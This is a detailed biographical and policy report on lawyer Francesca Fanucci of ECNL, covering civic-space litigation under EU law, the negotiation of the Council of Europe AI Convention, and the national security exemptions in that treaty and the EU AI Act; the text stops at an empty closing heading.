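# Francesca Fanucci: legal career and work on civic space, digital rights and AI

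## Legal career and work at ECNL

Francesca Fanucci is an Italian and British lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an organisation in The Hague that works on laws affecting civil society. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), she is known mainly for representing non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe committee that wrote the first binding international treaty on AI, and for publicly criticising that treaty.

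The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union (EU), though the two share a flag and are often confused. It is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine, which are not in the EU. It works largely through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The EU has 27 members, all of which also belong to the Council of Europe. EU institutions pass laws that apply in those countries, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a government that breaks them to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

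The Council of Europe and the EU each adopted a law on AI in 2024. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), adopted in May, commits the states that join it to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act, an EU regulation, bans some uses of AI and places duties on those who build or use high-risk systems.

### ECNL and civic space

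ECNL works on civic space, the legal and practical room people have to associate, assemble, speak and take part in public decisions. Its *Annual Activity Report 2020* (2022) describes its mission as creating laws and policies under which individuals, movements and organisations can exercise these freedoms. ECNL works in more than 28 countries, according to Just Peace The Hague's *European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL)*, and counts privacy among the freedoms it defends.

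In May 2024 the EU adopted a package of rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, which member states are due to apply from July 2027. Stricter checks on customers could threaten civic space by making it harder for human rights groups to open bank accounts, which they need to pay staff and receive grants. ECNL and four other organisations raised this with the European Banking Authority, the EU agency drafting the detailed standards. According to ECNL's *Impact Report 2025* (2025), the revised drafts no longer treat nonprofit customers as increasing a bank's risk, and they treat charities the same as anyone else who raises money through crowdfunding. This is ECNL's account of its own success, and some of the standards were not yet final when it published the report.

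### Career and posts

Fanucci has worked in international and EU law for over 20 years, according to her author page at Just Security, an online law and policy journal, and her biography from the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC). MJRC lists her fields as civic freedoms, digital rights, AI, neurotechnology, media regulation and impact assessments. Neither source includes a degree, a professional qualification, an earlier employer or the year she joined ECNL.

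In August 2021, Fanucci was a member of a group of experts who helped the legal committee of the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body in the Americas, to develop its first Declaration on Neuroscience, Neurotechnology and Human Rights. Neurotechnology means devices that record or alter brain activity, such as implants and sensor headsets. Lawyers took an interest in it because these recordings may expose things a person never chose to disclose, and altering brain activity may interfere with how a person thinks or acts. The OAS committee is an advisory body, so its declarations do not bind governments as a ratified treaty does. Just Security records Fanucci's membership of the group but not which parts of the text she worked on.

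Her later appointments are mostly at the Council of Europe. She represented its Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations (CINGO) at the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which negotiated the Convention, and at an expert committee on generative AI and freedom of expression. She also belongs to two expert networks, one at MJRC and one at the International Council on Environmental Economics and Development (I-CEED).

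Both biographies call Fanucci a Senior Legal Advisor, but by May 2026 ECNL's *Team* page listed her as Head of Law and Policy. The change probably came no earlier than 2024. Just Security used the older title in a biography that already mentions the expert committee on generative AI, and International Journalism Festival's *Giulia Lucchese*, a profile of a Council of Europe legal adviser, dates the Council's guidance note on that subject to 2024–2025. ECNL also lists a Director of Law and Policy, Eszter Hartay, and a Head of Digital, Marlena Wisniak, but the page does not describe how the three divide the work.

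### Using EU law to defend civic space

Under the older title, Fanucci led ECNL's work on how civil society organisations can use EU law to defend fundamental rights and civic space. Laws on associations, protests and charities are mostly national, so an NGO whose parliament has recently passed a hostile law may see little reason to look at EU regulations.

Many of the hostile laws of recent years follow a Russian model. A 2012 law requires any Russian NGO that takes money from abroad and engages in what the law calls "political activity" to register itself as a "foreign agent". NGOs that do not register risk administrative or even criminal penalties. *The Spreading Impact of Restrictive 'Foreign Agent' Laws*, an article by other contributors to Just Security, traces similar laws and bills through Kyrgyzstan and Georgia and into the EU. In April 2024, Slovakia's parliament gave a first reading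 to a bill covering NGOs that receive more than 5,000 euros a year from abroad. A few months later, a Bulgarian party proposed a threshold of 500 euros. The Council of Europe included the spread of such laws and cuts in funding from the United States among its reasons for studying European NGOs in 2024 and 2025.

Lawyers at the Open Society Justice Initiative, which brings human rights cases, argue in *The Use of EU Law to Protect Civic Space* that EU law offers NGOs two advantages here. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects certain rights in more detail than the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's older treaty. A national judge can also rely directly on EU law to suspend a national law, so an NGO may get relief from a court in its own country.

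However, the Charter binds national governments only when they are implementing EU law. An NGO therefore cannot go to court arguing only that a new law violates the Charter's guarantee of free association. It must first find another EU rule that the law affects, and that rule may have nothing to do with civil liberties.

ECNL wrote a handbook to help NGOs with this search. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, it covers what EU law is, when an organisation can use it to challenge a national measure, and which legal routes and resources are available. Olivier De Schutter, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, wrote in the foreword that ECNL had filled a gap and that the need was, unfortunately, real. In one example from ECNL's summary of the handbook, the link to EU law is the Common Provisions Regulation, which governs how member states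 spend money from several EU funds, read together with the treaty article that obliges members to cooperate loyally with the EU. The example turns to Articles 11 and 12 of the Charter, on expression and on assembly and association, only after establishing that link. The handbook illustrates the kind of work Fanucci led, but it is an ECNL publication and not evidence of her own arguments.

Hungary has tested the method in practice. In 2017 its government adopted a law that imposed registration and disclosure duties on NGOs with foreign donors. The European Commission brought proceedings, and in June 2020 the CJEU ruled against Hungary. Here the hook was money. A donation from abroad is capital crossing a border, and the free movement of capital is one of the EU's founding rules. Once the judges had found a restriction on capital, they could examine the law under the Charter as well, and they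 found that it also violated privacy and freedom of association. According to Open Society Foundations' *European Union Court Rejects Hungarian NGO Funding Law*, the CJEU had never before affirmed that EU law protects freedom of association. (The foundations had a stake in the dispute: the Hungarian government had been attacking their founder, George Soros.)

Hungary repealed the law in 2021, ten months after the ruling and about four years after adopting it, which is a long time for a small organisation to operate under a law later found illegal. But in December 2023 the government introduced the Protection of National Sovereignty Act, which created an office to investigate groups suspected of serving foreign interests. One of the first groups it investigated was the Hungarian branch of Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation. The Commission went back to the CJEU in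 October 2024.

The Commission's part in both cases points to the main weakness of the approach, which is that the strongest remedies belong to EU institutions. The Commission can start proceedings and later seek financial penalties, and it can withhold EU money. Member governments can suspend a state's voting rights. NGOs can ask a national court to refer a question to the CJEU, but otherwise they have to persuade officials to act. This helps explain much of ECNL's recent work. It has designed Monitoring Action for Civic Space, a scheme through which national groups send country reports and early warnings to EU decision-makers, and seven countries took part in a pilot in 2025. It has also trained NGOs. ECNL's *Upholding civic freedoms with legal and strategic support* describes a meeting with Slovak groups on how to use EU law against new restrictions, and similar sessions for groups from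 Bulgaria and Croatia.

### Standards for new technologies

Fanucci's job also involves technology. MJRC describes her as working mostly on projects at the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the EU to develop standards for new technologies that affect civic freedoms, including free expression and peaceful assembly, both online and offline.

ECNL thanks Fanucci as one of 21 colleagues who supported its work in 2025 but does not link her to a particular project. The work described below is therefore ECNL's as an organisation, and she may have contributed little to some of it.

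One project dealt with content moderation, the process of deciding which posts to remove from online platforms. Platforms have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for parts of this work. ECNL's researchers reviewed over 200 academic papers and analysed the practice under international human rights law. They saw most promise in using the models to support people by sorting difficult cases for human moderators, explaining decisions to users and speeding up appeals. They were much more worried about models that simply delete posts. Protest and dissident speech is often scarce in the models' training data. Most platforms also buy or borrow a model from one of a few developers, so a small number of systems shape what a great many people can say.

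ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights also wrote a guide to fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation works out, before using an AI system, whose rights it could harm. The AI Act requires such an assessment from some users of high-risk systems. A separate ECNL framework sets out how developers should consult the people a system will affect, early enough for their answers to change the design. ECNL tested the framework with Discord, a social media platform, on safety tools for teenagers, and with the city of Amsterdam on "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces. ECNL reports that residents' views led to changes in the Amsterdam system. Both partners had volunteered, so it is unclear how well the framework would work with developers who are reluctant to consult.

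ECNL's work on technology and EU law overlapped in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament rushed through amendments that criminalised LGBTQI+ demonstrations and widened the use of facial recognition at public events. ECNL was concerned partly that people might stay at home if they expected the police to scan, identify and punish them. The AI Act gave opponents of the law a new legal argument, because it bars the police, with narrow exceptions, from using real-time biometric scanning to identify people in public. ECNL, European Digital Rights, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union concluded in a joint analysis that the Hungarian law probably violated the Act. ECNL then coordinated an open letter in which more than 40 organisations urged the Commission to investigate.

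The deterrent did not stop a record crowd, estimated at 200,000 to 300,000 people, from marching at Budapest Pride. The legal campaign has achieved less. Observers saw facial recognition vans at the Budapest and Pécs marches, and the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. A year after the amendments passed, ECNL reported that the use of facial recognition in Hungary remained unchallenged, and hoped that the 2026 change of government would lead to repeal.

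## Representing NGOs in the AI treaty negotiations

Fanucci represented CINGO at the CAI and had a seat on the committee but no vote. Governments wrote the text of the Convention in a smaller drafting group that NGOs could not join.

### From CAHAI to the Convention

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, named AI a priority in July 2019. That September, it set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to advise on whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it should contain. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), uses interviews and documents to reconstruct what followed. Only member states took decisions at CAHAI, but NGOs, companies and academics could speak, send written comments and join its working groups.

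In December 2020, CAHAI argued for a new, binding treaty. A consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses and showed broad support for a treaty, but respondents disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong its enforcement should be. CAHAI finished its work in December 2021 with a report on the possible elements of a legal framework, which became the blueprint for the Convention.

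The CAI replaced CAHAI in January 2022 and held its first plenary in April. In June it received its mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but the talks made little progress for months. The EU was still arguing over the AI Act, and the European Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Commission officials therefore deliberately slowed the CAI down until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November. According to Hoxtell, serious negotiations began only in spring 2023.

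After that the negotiations went quickly. The CAI had released a revised "zero draft", the starting text for the talks, in February 2023, and released a consolidated working draft in July. Negotiators finished the final draft in March 2024, after about a year of serious bargaining. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September.

### CINGO's seat and who filled it

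Each member state had a vote in the CAI, while non-member states, international organisations, companies and NGOs attended without one. Ten non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Uruguay, sent delegates to the plenary that finalised the draft. The United Kingdom had 14 people on the list for that meeting, and Fanucci was the only person listed for CINGO.

CINGO brings together international NGOs that have a formal status at the Council of Europe. This report calls Fanucci an observer because she could not vote, but the Council of Europe's participant lists place CINGO among the organisation's internal bodies, such as the Parliamentary Assembly and the Commissioner for Human Rights. Campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch appear under a separate heading.

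Outside groups had to apply for admission to the committee, and every member state had to agree. The European consumer organisation BEUC was still a candidate in January 2023, and Pour Demain was still a candidate in April 2023, although both could already send people to plenaries. Access Now and Human Rights Watch had been admitted, but neither sent anyone to the plenaries of January 2023, April 2023 or March 2024.

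ECNL took part through CINGO and has no entry of its own in the lists for April 2023 and March 2024. In July 2023 it described itself as CINGO's "expert representative" in the CAI, but did not explain how CINGO had chosen it. Fanucci, though employed by ECNL, therefore represented a much wider group of NGOs on the committee.

Official lists show Fanucci representing CINGO at five or more plenaries, each time with the title of Senior Legal Advisor at ECNL. The earliest of these lists is the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the third plenary, on 11–13 January 2023, where she shared the role with Didier Schretter, chair of an association for media education. She was CINGO's only representative in the *List of Participants* (2023) for the fifth plenary, on 19–21 April, and the *List of Participants* (2024) for the tenth, on 11–14 March 2024, when the CAI completed the draft.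 After the Convention's adoption, she appears in the *List of Participants* (2024) for 17–19 September and the *List of Participants* (2024) for 26–28 November.

These lists are good evidence of her role and her attendance. They contain nothing about what she argued.

### The closed drafting group

NGOs had been able to join CAHAI's working groups, but by late January 2023 states at the CAI had set up a drafting group only for themselves. The group also excluded participants from the Council of Europe's own structures, so CINGO's unusual standing did not help Fanucci.

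According to Hoxtell, government officials argued that a states-only group would work faster and that its members would speak more candidly. Leaks about the talks and countries' positions had complicated the bargaining. The European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, and Hoxtell reports that both accepted limits on NGOs' role.

The worry about leaks was real, and diplomats often negotiate in private. But this put NGOs at a serious disadvantage, because lobbyists cannot tell whom to persuade unless they know which government wants to weaken a clause.

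Observers could still attend the plenaries and speak there. The CAI also sent them drafts of the treaty and invited comments, but the timetable left them little time to prepare any. NGOs often repeated their written comments in plenary to make sure the committee had registered them.

The drafting group's papers were also confidential, which made it hard for observers to consult the people they represented. This must have been a particular problem for CINGO, because Fanucci represented many separate organisations, while an organisation like AlgorithmWatch can form a view among its own staff.

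Companies faced the same restrictions but had less at stake. They saw early on that the Convention would create no new direct obligations for them, so they said little. Meta sent three people to the January 2023 plenary and Microsoft sent two. By April neither was sending anyone, and neither attended in March 2024.

### The joint statements of January and July 2023

NGOs responded to their exclusion with a joint statement to the committee. Seven organisations signed the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), dated 28 January: Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, BEUC, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, CINGO, Global Partners Digital and Homo Digitalis. They described themselves as observers "that are not part of the drafting group" and set out their requests to the group's members.

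Their first request was that CAHAI's final report should serve as the baseline for the treaty, which would have stopped states from reopening points that CAHAI had settled with NGOs in the room. They also asked for:

- a treaty that covered both public and private uses of AI, with no blanket exemptions, and that included national security and "dual use" systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses;
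- bans on systems that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, such as discriminatory uses of biometrics and mass surveillance by police or border authorities;
- compulsory, published impact assessments for AI used by public bodies;
- effective remedies for people whom AI harms, and independent oversight both nationally and at the Council of Europe;
- measures against algorithmic bias, and explicit references to human dignity and the presumption of innocence.

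The signatories also cited a judgment that the EU's Court of Justice had given that week on the transparency of committee meetings. They conceded that it did not bind the Council of Europe, but used it to make the point to the CAI that the EU was moving away from closed drafting.

The second statement went to the CAI's chair and secretariat on 4 July, just before the committee released its consolidated draft. ECNL published it as *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The signatories took a sharper tone than in the first statement, writing that they "deeply regret" the decision to keep them out of the drafting group. They cut their demands to a few priorities: a broad definition of AI with no blanket exemptions for defence or national security, compulsory impact assessments, clear criteria for banning unacceptable systems, and effective remedies with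 independent oversight.

The number of signatories had grown to eleven. *Battle in Strasbourg*, Müller's article for AlgorithmWatch, lists the seven from January together with ALLAI, Digitale Gesellschaft Switzerland, Fair Trials and Pour Demain. ECNL endorsed the statement but did not sign it, probably because only organisations with their own place on the CAI signed, and ECNL's place belonged to CINGO. Other endorsers included the Nigeria Network of NGOs, Transparência Brasil and several doctoral students in machine learning. ECNL was more involved than an ordinary endorser, since anyone who wanted to add their name had to email ECNL.

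Neither statement names Fanucci or any other individual signatory. CINGO signed both while she was representing it, so she very probably knew of them and may have helped to write them. But they are joint positions of the signatory organisations and cannot be quoted as her own words.

### How much influence observers had

Hoxtell concludes that the participating NGOs and companies had limited influence on the result, and that restricting their participation weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy. However, Hoxtell credits NGOs with some gains, including Article 16, which requires states to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a passage stating that the security activities the Convention exempts must still respect international law. NGOs also secured additions to the explanatory report, the official commentary on the treaty, including language on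 environmental impact assessments. The commentary matters because the European Court of Human Rights could consult it when interpreting the Convention.

The evidence for these gains is fairly thin. Hoxtell relies on the same interview for Article 16 and the security passage, and NGOs and governments each have a reason to say that observers made a difference, since NGOs can show their funders results and governments can show that the process was open. However, government officials as well as NGOs told Hoxtell that NGOs' arguments had affected negotiating positions and the wording of the treaty.

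The final text of the Convention met some of the demands NGOs made in July 2023. It provides for the impact assessments and remedies they wanted. They also asked for criteria for banning unacceptable systems, but the Convention leaves national authorities to decide whether to impose bans. NGOs opposed a blanket exemption for national security but failed to prevent it. Other parties may deserve the credit even for the demands that were met. Hoxtell attributes the provisions on remedies partly to the European Commission, which had its own reasons for wanting them.

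NGOs wanted a strict treaty but few governments did, which was probably a bigger obstacle than the closed drafting group. The Commission and many EU states, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred a looser text that more countries would join. They risked little by this, because the AI Act would bind them regardless of the Convention. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexibility, above all on whether the treaty should apply to companies. A seat in the drafting group would have let Fanucci observe the governments' negotiations, but not vote.

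NGOs and governments disagreed over how the treaty should cover research and development. NGOs wanted clear duties from the earliest stage of an AI system's life, and some called for compulsory assessments at the design stage. Governments feared that this would stifle innovation. The compromise acknowledges, as NGOs had asked, that risks arise during design and development, but it leaves states to decide what to do about them instead of imposing the duties NGOs wanted.

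### Committee work after adoption

The CAI next worked to help states put the Convention into practice. In November 2024 it published HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA offers a way to carry out the assessments that the Convention requires. MEA Tech Watch's *Council of Europe Participates in AI-Forward Summit 2025 in Tunis* describes it as covering the whole life of a system. The subject is close to ECNL's work on impact assessments under the AI Act, and Fanucci attended the CAI's plenary that month, but there is no record of what she contributed to the method.

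She also represented CINGO on the expert committee on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), which produced a non-binding guidance note for governments. Her Just Security biography does not credit her with any part of the note.

By late 2025, CINGO had a different representative at the CAI. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) for the fourteenth plenary, on 3–5 November, names Simon Mathijssen and includes neither Fanucci nor ECNL. The United States, which had seven delegates at the plenary that finalised the treaty, sent its apologies. Ghana and Ecuador now attended as observer states, and officials and experts from countries including Brazil, India and South Korea took part in a special hearing.

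The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. Its apparent successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, first met in April 2026. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) shows the same chair, the Spanish law professor Mario Hernández Ramos, and many of the same government delegates.

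## The exemption for national security and defence

In August 2023, while governments were still negotiating the AI Act and the Convention, Fanucci co-wrote an article against exempting national security and defence from either. Her co-author was Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for new international law on autonomous weapons. ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023), dated 22 August, announced the article. Joint statements that year made a similar demand, but this article is credited to Fanucci by name.

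### The argument of the article

*What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, by Fanucci and Connolly, begins with the combined effect of the two laws. Negotiators on both were considering leaving out AI for military purposes, national defence and national security. If both laws excluded these systems, no common European rules would cover them. Fanucci and Connolly accept that each government could still pass its own law, but they expect differing national rules to be ineffective because defence policies are interconnected and have effects across borders.

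They then show that an exemption would cover far more than weapons. Armed forces also use AI to sort job applications and train pilots, for example, and Ukraine's defence ministry has used Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool, to identify Russians. Even non-lethal systems can violate privacy or discriminate, and the authors mention an Amazon recruitment tool that ended up favouring men. Many systems are also "dual use". Software that recognises threats for an army, for example, can train a self-driving car to recognise dangers in the street.

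Their main example of abuse is Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group sold nominally for national security and defence. Governments that bought it used it to hack the phones of dissidents, journalists, lawyers and officials.

The article's central claim, which Fanucci and Connolly quote from earlier ECNL work, is that an AI system banned by the AI Act as an unacceptable risk could be "resuscitated" or "recycled" if a government declared that it was for national security. Fanucci and Connolly therefore asked the EU and the Council of Europe for no blanket exemptions, and for risk and impact assessments before anyone deploys these systems and throughout their use.

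The examples support only part of this argument. Pegasus is good evidence that governments will apply a security label too broadly, but it was never a banned civilian product that returned under a new name. Most of the dual-use technologies cited moved the other way, from military to civilian use. Whether a banned system could return would depend on the final wording of the clauses, which negotiators had not yet settled.

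### How the clauses changed

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act excluded systems exclusively for military purposes. ECNL (2022) objected that neither the proposal nor the EU treaty provisions it relied on defined "military purposes". *Packed with Loopholes* (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024), an assessment by ECNL and two other organisations, says the exemption for national security entered the Act only in the last stages of closed talks between the EU institutions.

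The Convention also began with a narrow exclusion. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) excluded only AI for national defence. It allowed certain procedural rights, such as the right to human review of a decision, to be limited for national security, but only where necessary and proportionate. It would also have banned public authorities from using AI to identify people by biometrics, with no exception for security services. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from January, still excluded only defence but no longer had a separate article on banned practices.

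By July 2023 even the defence exclusion had gone. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) instead allowed exceptions to the treaty's principles, on grounds including security and defence, where a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. This draft was in circulation when Fanucci and Connolly published their article. The CAI's chair had proposed these passages and the committee had not yet discussed them, so Fanucci and Connolly had reason to think an exemption was still a risk.

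In September, CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) offered the negotiators two alternatives. The first was to leave national security out of the text, so that national courts would weigh it against human rights under existing treaties. Failing that, the Convention should mention it only as a ground for restrictions that are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. Seven other observers endorsed the paper, according to ECNL. The paper names no author, though Fanucci was representing CINGO at the time.

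The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* of 18 December 2023 contained four options for national security and a proposal to exclude defence. Option C came closest to CINGO's request because it allowed a state to restrict the treaty's provisions only for activities "necessary to protect essential national security interests". Option A did not require states to apply the treaty at all to AI that protects those interests, provided they complied with international law and respected democratic institutions.

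The final clause follows Option A, with changes that favour governments. It drops the word "essential" and covers activities "related to the protection of" security, which is broader than AI "to protect" security. The condition about international law now begins "with the understanding that" instead of "if". A state that violated human rights law arguably lost the exemption under the December wording, but this is less clear under the final wording.

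In April 2024, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly tried to narrow the exemption by proposing limits on states' ability to restrict the treaty on security grounds, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The Assembly's legal committee nonetheless welcomed the completed draft in Ævarsdóttir's report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention a month later with the exemption in place.

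### What the final clauses exclude

Article 2(3) of the AI Act preserves member states' powers over national security. It also excludes any AI system that a public body or private company sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, largely removes the protection against recycling that the word "exclusively" seems to offer. Read alone, the word suggests that a system with a civilian use stays under the Act. But according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, a system sold for civilian or police purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security, even without modifying it. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret the law. On this point the final text supports the central claim of Fanucci and Connolly's article.

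The Convention has separate clauses for national security and defence. Under Article 3(2) of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024), a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to do so. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty entirely.

A state that uses the security exemption must still comply with international law, including its human rights obligations, and respect its democratic institutions and processes. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right, and it must be necessary and proportionate where the state's existing treaties require that. The report adds that the convention still covers dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated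 to national security, and regular police work as long as national security is not at stake. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention. Article 3(4) attaches no conditions to the defence exclusion, and the report notes only that international law still covers defence and that the drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

A state that relies on Article 3(2) avoids the treaty's specific duties, such as assessing and documenting an AI system's risks, arranging oversight, and giving affected people enough information to contest a decision. The periodic reports that states must submit need only cover how they apply the treaty to public authorities and private actors under Article 3(1), not exempt activities. Other governments therefore have no routine way to check whether a state is meeting the exemption's conditions.

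Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", as ECNL does. The label is fair in one respect, because the clause exempts national security activities from the whole treaty without requiring a state to show that this is necessary. SecurityWeek later used the clause to illustrate Fanucci's comments to the press about the treaty's caveats, but the magazine chose that example itself.

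### One facial recognition system, two users

Cameras in a city square might compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. The police could use the system to look for suspects, and a security service could use the same system to counter a threat to the state.

| | Police force | Security service |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Banned, except to find missing people or abduction victims, prevent terrorist attacks or identify suspects in serious crimes | Outside the Act if the use is exclusively for national security |
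| Convention | Permitted, but the state must protect privacy, provide oversight and remedies, assess the risks and consider whether a ban is needed | The state need not apply the treaty, but must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions |

The rules in the police column are less strict than they look. Day and colleagues point out that the police can skip the impact assessment in urgent cases, and that the public would not be able to see the assessments anyway.

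The result under both laws depends on the purpose of the surveillance, which the government usually states. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so the police could try to use it too, for example by describing a protest as a threat to the state. But the Act would apply to a security service that helped the police catch burglars. ECNL's case against Hungary's 2025 law on facial recognition at public events depends on this distinction, because the ban ECNL cites covers law enforcement.

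### Do other laws fill the gap?

One defence of the exemption is that the EU had no power to do what Fanucci and Connolly wanted. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. *Recital 24* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites this article to justify excluding military and defence systems. The EU's 2025 proposal to join the Convention, reproduced by EU Monitor, also cites it and notes that both the AI Act and the Convention exclude national security. But Article 4(2) cannot explain the Convention's exemption, because it limits only the EU's powers.

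The CJEU has not allowed governments to escape EU law simply by invoking national security. Its main ruling on the subject, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), concerned surveillance rules that required telecoms companies to keep customer data. The court held that the national security exception covers only what the state does itself, so EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. It also limited national security to threats, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country or its institutions, and distinguished these from the general risk of crime and disorder.

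Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, writes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) arguably contradicts this ruling, because it exempts private companies as well as the state. Day and colleagues also think it conflicts with the court's case law. This is not certain, because the judges were deciding whether national surveillance measures fell under an existing EU privacy law. They did not decide that the EU must regulate every use of AI that it has the power to regulate, and legislators are normally free to give a new law a narrow scope. The ruling is stronger evidence against the claim that Article 4(2) left the EU no choice, since it suggests that the AI Act could have covered at least some of the work that private companies do for security services.

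The ruling also limits the exemption in practice. According to Vogiatzoglou, EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when a security service uses personal data that a company or the police collected. In the example above, a service that compared faces with a police database would have to comply with those laws, but it might not have to if it used only its own cameras and watchlist.

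Vogiatzoglou expects commercial pressure to limit the exemption too. Security agencies may lack the money and skills to build their own systems, and developers may find it unprofitable to make a separate product just to avoid the AI Act. But recital 24 weakens this argument, since a security service can buy the version made for the police and use it for a purpose the Act does not cover.

Another defence of the exemption is that the European Convention on Human Rights still applies. The Convention does not exclude national security, and it allows restrictions on security grounds only where they are lawful, necessary and proportionate. This constrains the Council of Europe's members, but CINGO replied in its September 2023 paper that the AI treaty would also be open to countries the Convention does not bind, such as the United States, Canada and Japan. The final clause does not solve this problem,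 because it requires each state to follow only the international law that already applies to it.

In Europe, the human rights treaty still does not replace the assessments that Fanucci and Connolly asked for. People generally go to court after a violation, and someone a security service has secretly scanned may never find out. An assessment made beforehand leaves records that a court or watchdog could examine later.

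### ECNL's assessment and later developments

In April 2024, ECNL published its overall assessment of the AI Act with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Civic Forum. Fanucci is not among the four named authors, so it gives ECNL's position but not necessarily hers. Day and colleagues conclude that the Act fails to protect civic space and the rule of law, and that it makes national security "a largely digital rights-free zone". They warn that governments could use the exemption to introduce mass biometric surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. They think the danger is greatest in countries where the rule of law is already weak. They accept that national security can justify exceptions, but want these assessed case by case.

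"Rights-free" is too strong, because human rights law and much of data protection law still apply. The paper makes a stronger point when it asks how anyone could verify that a security use is justified. It also argues that the AI Act was decisive in getting a similar exemption into the Convention. This is plausible, because the European Commission did not want the two texts to conflict, but the drafts do not show which governments proposed the clause.

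The AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. It is hard to tell whether any state has since relied on the exemption, because exempt systems fall outside the Act's registration and reporting duties. *KI-Gesetz der EU* (Euronews, 2026) reported a dispute in Italy in July over facial recognition, and *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the country had switched on a real-time system by 1 October. That alone does not show that Italy used the exemption, since the Act also allows the police some real-time uses.

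The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the exemption. The wording in *Article 2*, an online copy of the amended text, matches the earlier version in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The amendment kept the existing bans and added two, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. One of the new bans, on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

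The amendment also postponed the duties on many high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Mondaq. Until then, police forces do not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements either when they use facial recognition in ways it does not ban, such as searching recorded footage. For now, the exemption therefore mainly frees security services from the bans.

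## Criticism of the treaty's wording and its rules for companies

Nine states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, signed the Convention alongside the EU in Vilnius on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Fanucci told Reuters that it had been "watered down" into broad principles instead of "prescriptive rights and obligations". She called its wording "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it raised serious questions about legal certainty and enforcement. She also criticised the exemption for national security and the lighter scrutiny of private companies, saying, "This double standard is disappointing." DW's *US, UK, EU sign international AI treaty* (2024) included some of these comments on the day of the signing, and Global Government Forum's *First global AI treaty signed by US, UK and EU governments* (2024) gave a longer version twelve days later.

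ECNL had already made most of these points in a statement of 6 June, *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024). Writing as CINGO's representative, it said it could not fully celebrate the treaty, and mocked a recurring phrase in the text by suggesting that it might be better to "seek to ensure" a lame duck tomorrow. It complained of imprecise duties, blanket exemptions and double standards for the public and private sectors. It also objected that the treaty had no general principle on protecting health and the environment, a point missing from Fanucci's published comments. ECNL and Fanucci used nearly the same words about legal certainty, so she was probably giving Reuters the organisation's settled position. She may also have helped to write the statement, which names no author.

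### From rights to principles

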